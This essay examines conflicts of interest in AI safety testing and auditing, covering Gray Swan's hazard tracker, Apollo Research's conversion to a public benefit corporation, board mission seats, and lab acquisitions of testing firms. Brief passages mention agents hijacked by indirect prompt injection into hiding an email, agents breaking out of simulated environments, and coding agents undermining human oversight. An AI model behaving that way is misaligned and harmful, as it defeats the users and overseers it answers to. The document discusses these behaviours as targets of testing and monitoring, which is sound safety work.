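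The Frontier Hazard Tracker addresses part of the problem because Gray Swan, rather than the developers, pays for the public evaluations. But those developers are also current or potential customers for its private tests. Gray Swan has also evaluated its own product on its own benchmark, since the tracker's changelog lists results for a Cygnet version of a model. Publishing that result is better than hiding it, but it deserves less weight than a result from an outside test.

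OpenAI's position in the tracker deserves the same caution. Its GPT-6.2 Astra had one of the lowest cheating rates in a ranking published by a company whose chief scientist sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The score may well be right, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust because the test items are private.

Other evaluators have stricter rules about money. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses free credits to run their models. It therefore has no paying client to lose, but it still depends on the companies for access. Apollo Research charges market rates but refuses any payment that depends on the results, and it recuses staff who have a stake in the company under test. Apollo still has an incentive to seek repeat business, but no individual tester should profit directly from a favourable finding.

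*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published in January 2026, would allow for-profit auditors under tighter conditions. It proposes registers of conflicts, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell. The last of these would affect Gray Swan most, because if it became an auditor, it might have to choose between auditing a lab and selling protection to that lab.

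Rules about payment don't determine who controls publication. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. Some details of a model's weaknesses are kept secret for good reason, but a redaction could also remove an embarrassing finding along with information that is dangerous to publish. METR's refusal of lab money doesn't prevent this.

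### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The best experimental evidence on this kind of conflict comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required each plant to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

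The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system. They chose these plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old arrangement.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

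The Gujarat trial supports worries about letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. It gives less support to the idea that auditors must be nonprofits, because the auditors were private businesses under both systems. But the researchers changed several things together, so the main result doesn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy.

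AI testing also differs from the pollution testing in Gujarat, where there was a legal limit and a second engineer could repeat the measurement. Most AI hazards have no comparable limit, and two competent teams may get different results because one is better at attacking models. Labs also have a reason to want harsh private tests, because they can then fix weaknesses before release. That reason is weaker when the results will appear in a system card or decide whether a model passes an audit. The Gujarat figures therefore can't predict how often AI testers skew their findings, but the incentive to do so will be most similar when a developer needs a passing result.

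Repeating measurements is probably the easiest part to copy. A government institute could rerun a random sample of Gray Swan's tests, including some that models passed, and publish how often its results matched Gray Swan's. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already hold all the attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, so they could start by checking whether the judges scored them correctly. Christiano's seat on OpenAI's committee would give CAISI its own conflict of interest, but his recusal from model evaluations already addresses it.

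## Does profit help or distort AI safety work?

People in AI safety disagree about whether their work belongs in for-profit companies at all. Most of those arguing have a stake in the answer, because they run safety companies, train founders or direct charitable funding.

### What customers reward

Kat Woods, who runs a career advice service for people entering AI safety, tells founders that they can start a for-profit but should try a nonprofit first. She says for-profits "massively distort your incentives" because customers usually want a product that makes their own lives better now, whatever it does for anyone else. Donors usually want to improve the world too, so pleasing them shifts the work only towards their view of what matters. She makes an exception for expensive projects that the field's few large funders have turned down.

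A commenter with long experience of nonprofit boards replied that customers at least give fast feedback. Grants come once a year and results are hard to measure, so a nonprofit can operate for years without having any effect. Woods answered that sales show only whether a product solves the customer's immediate problem, so a company can keep getting better at selling something that does nothing for safety.

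The commenter's best example was a test that detects dangerous autonomy in AI agents. Such a test achieves nothing unless labs adopt it, so a sale is progress. Woods conceded that profit and impact are more closely aligned in such cases, but warned that the test might have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A sale can show that a lab found the test useful, but someone still has to check whether it is related to catastrophic risk, preferably someone who doesn't earn money from the sale.

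Carol, lead writer of an essay from the nonprofit donation platform Manifund, favours for-profits but notes that they get paid only for benefits they can withhold from people who don't pay. Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone, so no single customer has reason to pay its full value. A lab will buy enough testing to protect its own business, which may be less than the rest of the world would want.

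### Capital and reach

*AI Safety Needs Startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026) makes the fullest case for safety companies. Mawby is building such a company, and Landes works for BlueDot, which trains people to start them. They argue that investors can supply far more money than donors, and faster. They put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and cite Flapping Airplanes, an AI lab that raised $180 million in one round, roughly what some of the largest safety funders give away in a year. Flapping Airplanes is not a safety company, however, so its round is weaker evidence of investors' interest in safety than the $40 million Gray Swan raised.

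Mawby and Landes argue more persuasively that safety checks needn't all happen inside the frontier labs. A request to an AI system passes through several companies' software, much as a card payment passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, each of which can catch fraud. They add that governments can more easily require a safeguard once companies can buy it.

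Carol offers a rough calculation of what growth is worth. Someone taxed at 37% can give a nonprofit a full dollar of untaxed income, but would have only 63 cents left after tax to put into a company. The nonprofit's advantage is:

1 / (1 − 0.37) − 1 ≈ 59%

Carol argues that a ten-percentage-point better chance of growing tenfold would be worth much more. That extra chance adds 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, or 90%, to expected size. The company still comes out ahead, but not by much, and it comes out behind if the extra chance is below about 6.5 points. The calculation also assumes that an organisation's usefulness grows in proportion to its size, which Woods disputes.

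A grantmaker at the philanthropic adviser Longview replied to Carol that donations to AI safety may soon become abundant, which would make this an unusually good time to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that more money would speed up grants if funders hold back because they fear backing something harmful.

One commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay wrote that AI safety companies have a very bad record of keeping to their principles and almost always end up making things worse. Someone replied that there are too few examples to establish a pattern. The strongest example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now helps push AI capabilities forward, but has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

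Anthropic is a poor guide to how profit might affect Gray Swan, because Anthropic competes to build the most capable models and a testing company doesn't have to. A testing company is more likely to move away from its safety goals by gradually changing what it tests and for whom.

### Hobbhahn's condition

Marius Hobbhahn is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) argues that a safety product is worth building only if what customers pay for also reduces the extreme risks from AI systems able to automate safety research. Such a system could, for example, run a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. If the product doesn't reduce those risks, he calls the idea "actively bad", because the need for revenue pulls people away from more useful work.

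The condition requires two kinds of transfer. First, solutions to today's commercial problems must help with catastrophic ones. Access controls, for instance, can stop a dishonest employee and might also stop a misaligned model. Second, lessons from present systems must apply to later ones. Hobbhahn expects them to because he thinks the systems that automate research will be scaled-up versions of current models, and he says that anyone who rejects this assumption should reject his conclusion too. He excludes theoretical research and most governance work because he sees no good market for them.

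One objection is that if safety products make money, ordinary companies will build them anyway. Hobbhahn answers that this would take years and that few people outside the safety field have the necessary expertise. A purely commercial company would also tend to respond only after failures, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

Hobbhahn describes how a safety company can go wrong. Labs that buy safety tests may offer more money for capability tests or training environments. Labs may also be too small a market, which would push the company towards selling to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with extreme risk. He warns that for each such step, a founder can find an argument that the extra revenue will eventually help safety. He published the essay alongside Apollo's conversion into a company, so the warning applies to him too.

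### Gray Swan under this test

Hobbhahn names Gray Swan as an example of this kind of company. Its work passes his test much more clearly in some areas than in others.

The chemical and biological weapons tests and the British government's AI cyberattack exercises relate most closely to catastrophic misuse. The reward-hacking tests and some of the company's precautions bear on loss of control. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan attacks its own simulated environments to see whether anything can escape, and watches for signs that an agent has broken out through an unknown software flaw.

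Keeping a customer-service chatbot from writing code, an example Kolter gives, is useful to the business but has almost no bearing on extreme risk.

Indirect prompt injection falls in between. Tricking an agent into hiding an urgent email is an ordinary security problem, but the same weakness could be disastrous in an agent that controls important infrastructure. These tests measure only whether an outsider can take over an agent. A model could resist every planted instruction and still pursue a harmful aim of its own, so a good score is not evidence against loss of control.

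Demand for the more relevant tests comes mainly from labs and governments. They also support contests. The prize pool of an agent challenge for the UK's AI Security Institute rose to $170,000 when Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined as sponsors, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. But Gray Swan raised its $40 million largely to reach ordinary businesses, the direction Hobbhahn warns about. The Frontier Hazard Tracker is some evidence that Gray Swan hasn't abandoned catastrophic risk, since the company pays for those tests itself. The tracker is also good advertising, so it would be stronger evidence if the company kept funding it after it stopped attracting customers.

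### Does safer AI spread faster?

Another worry is that effective safety products could do harm by encouraging wider use of AI, if businesses are holding back because it is unreliable. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay asked whether people would simply deploy less AI if nobody built safety monitors.

Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more effective. He thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, because the labs already have hundreds of people working on that full-time, and he saw little harm in other companies' programmers becoming more productive. The commenter replied that more useful products would also make developing the underlying models more profitable. Hobbhahn's answer covers the direct effect on capabilities but not this indirect effect through the labs' revenue.

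Gray Swan's own marketing gives the worry some support. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan Appoints Rob Jenks as Chief Strategy Officer*, says businesses are torn between launching AI with incomplete security and delaying it, and that this tension is "paralyzing innovation". Better security is a clear gain for businesses that would have launched anyway, but for those that would have waited, Gray Swan's product brings forward the launch and any risks the product doesn't catch. Nobody has published an estimate of how many customers fall into each group.

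### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project, meaning an existing nonprofit held its money and gave it legal standing. Charitable funding paid for its early work. Open Philanthropy granted it $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023) and later another $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research General Support*).

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It said demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expected safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape that market. Apollo said it had told its charitable funders from the start that it might convert, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

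The conversion raised a question of fairness to donors. If the company had taken the nonprofit's intellectual property for nothing, charitable money would have subsidised private investors. Apollo Research says it hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit the assessed price. That is the right procedure, but Apollo named neither the firm nor the price, so outsiders can't judge the valuation. Apollo also hadn't decided the nonprofit's future, though it said the remaining funds would go to work that fits the nonprofit's mission.

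The venture firm 50Y led the company's seed round, its first sale of shares to investors. The other backers were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, and the individual investors Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not disclose the amount.

Apollo said it would protect its research by building a separate product team and continuing to rely partly on philanthropy for governance work and some research. The division had become less simple by May, when Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described a monitoring team with research and product subteams that feed into each other. The team's product, Watcher, lets a company's security staff set limits on coding agents and block bad actions as they happen. It targets failures ranging from leaked secrets, an everyday business concern, to agents deliberately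 undermining human oversight.

Apollo was also still studying how deceptive behaviour arises in models, and was about to open a policy office in Washington. Neither is an obvious way to make money, so the conversion had not ended Apollo's unprofitable work in its first four months. Investors usually apply pressure later, when a company needs more money or misses its sales targets.

### What a mission seat can enforce

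Apollo's main safeguard against that pressure is to reserve the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors". These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, took the first of these seats.

The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the one mission director could question the other two, vote against them and resign in public, but not outvote them. If the board grows to five, the mission director's share of the votes falls from a third to a fifth, and the second mission seat only brings it back to a third. Under simple majority voting, the other directors could outvote the mission directors in each case. A veto over certain decisions, such as a sale, would give the mission directors real power,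 but Apollo has not announced one or said who can appoint or remove them. If ordinary shareholders can remove them, the seat protects the mission only while those shareholders support it.

PBC status adds less than its name suggests. Apollo's announcement doesn't name the state in which it incorporated, but Delaware is the usual choice for American start-ups. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance not only profit and the stated public purpose but also the interests of people the company affects. Several provisions make this duty hard to enforce:

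- Directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. A member of the public harmed by unsafe AI could not sue them for neglecting the mission.
- A balancing decision is protected if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.
- Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less. A mission director with no shares could not bring the case alone.
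- The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

The law therefore permits directors to put safety ahead of profit much more clearly than it requires them to. Carol similarly says that PBC status helps somewhat against investor pressure but is "definitely not sufficient". It does at least seem easy to adopt. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety company, commented on Hobbhahn's essay that no investor had seemed to care about the company's PBC status when it first raised money.

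### Luthien and Gray Swan

Luthien, a young safety organisation that makes products for coding agents, converted at about the same time and modelled its approach on Apollo's, but it had more immediate reasons. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that required a for-profit structure, and was still waiting for American tax authorities to rule on its charitable status. Hobbhahn had cited Seldon as close to his ideal of a programme in which founders test an idea before choosing a legal form, but for Luthien, joining the programme settled the choice.

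Luthien's charter allows a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" to elect one director, which answers the question of appointment that Apollo left open. But Luthien has put off filling the seat and set no deadline. In the meantime its protection comes from the founders, whose shares carry seven votes each. If they own a fraction *f* of all shares and every other share has one vote, they hold a majority when:

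7f > 1 − f, or f > 1/8

They could therefore sell almost seven-eighths of the company and still outvote everyone else. This protects the mission from investors, but the founders could still change their minds about it.

Gray Swan has announced nothing comparable. Its website states its mission, to "empower the world to use AI safely and securely", but this isn't legally binding. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) give its legal name as Gray Swan Security Inc. It could still be a public benefit corporation (PBC), because Delaware law doesn't require a PBC to say so in its name. The address in Gray Swan's second British contract suggests that it incorporated in Delaware, where the heading of a PBC's charter must identify it as one. Gray Swan hasn't published its charter, so the safest assumption is that it is an ordinary company whose commitment to safety depends on the people who run and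 own it.

### When the tester is sold

A sale can give a company new owners with different aims. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents. The price was undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026).

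Promptfoo was two years old and had 23 employees, but more than 350,000 developers had used its tools. Many of them were presumably testing products built on models from OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI promised to continue building Promptfoo's open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised users that they would keep providing service and support, and that the software would still work with many companies' models. OpenAI's announcement contains neither of those commitments, and the founders now depend on OpenAI to honour them.

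Promptfoo's users have some protection whatever OpenAI decides, because the code is open source and they can keep and adapt the versions already released. Gray Swan's customers would have less protection if an AI lab bought the company. Its most valuable asset is a private collection of attacks, including attacks on models from competing labs. The buyer could learn its rivals' weaknesses in detail, so those rivals would have good reason to stop using Gray Swan. Losing those customers might deter a buyer, but a lab that mainly wanted the staff or the data could accept the loss.

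Promptfoo's success also weakens part of Hobbhahn's case. The company's founders say they wanted to help developers test and release AI applications, and they found a large market within two years. Ordinary companies can evidently supply this kind of business security without much help from safety researchers. Hobbhahn's argument is more convincing for tests of catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which have fewer buyers.

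A buyer that doesn't develop frontier models threatens independence less, because it has no model of its own to favour. In November 2026 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company with no frontier model, agreed to buy Fiddler, which monitors AI systems, and Dreadnode, which tests them (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). But CrowdStrike sells security to businesses, so a testing company that such a buyer owned could stay independent of the labs and still lose its reason to study catastrophic risks. The most important vote for mission directors would be on an offer like this, and as a minority they could be outvoted.
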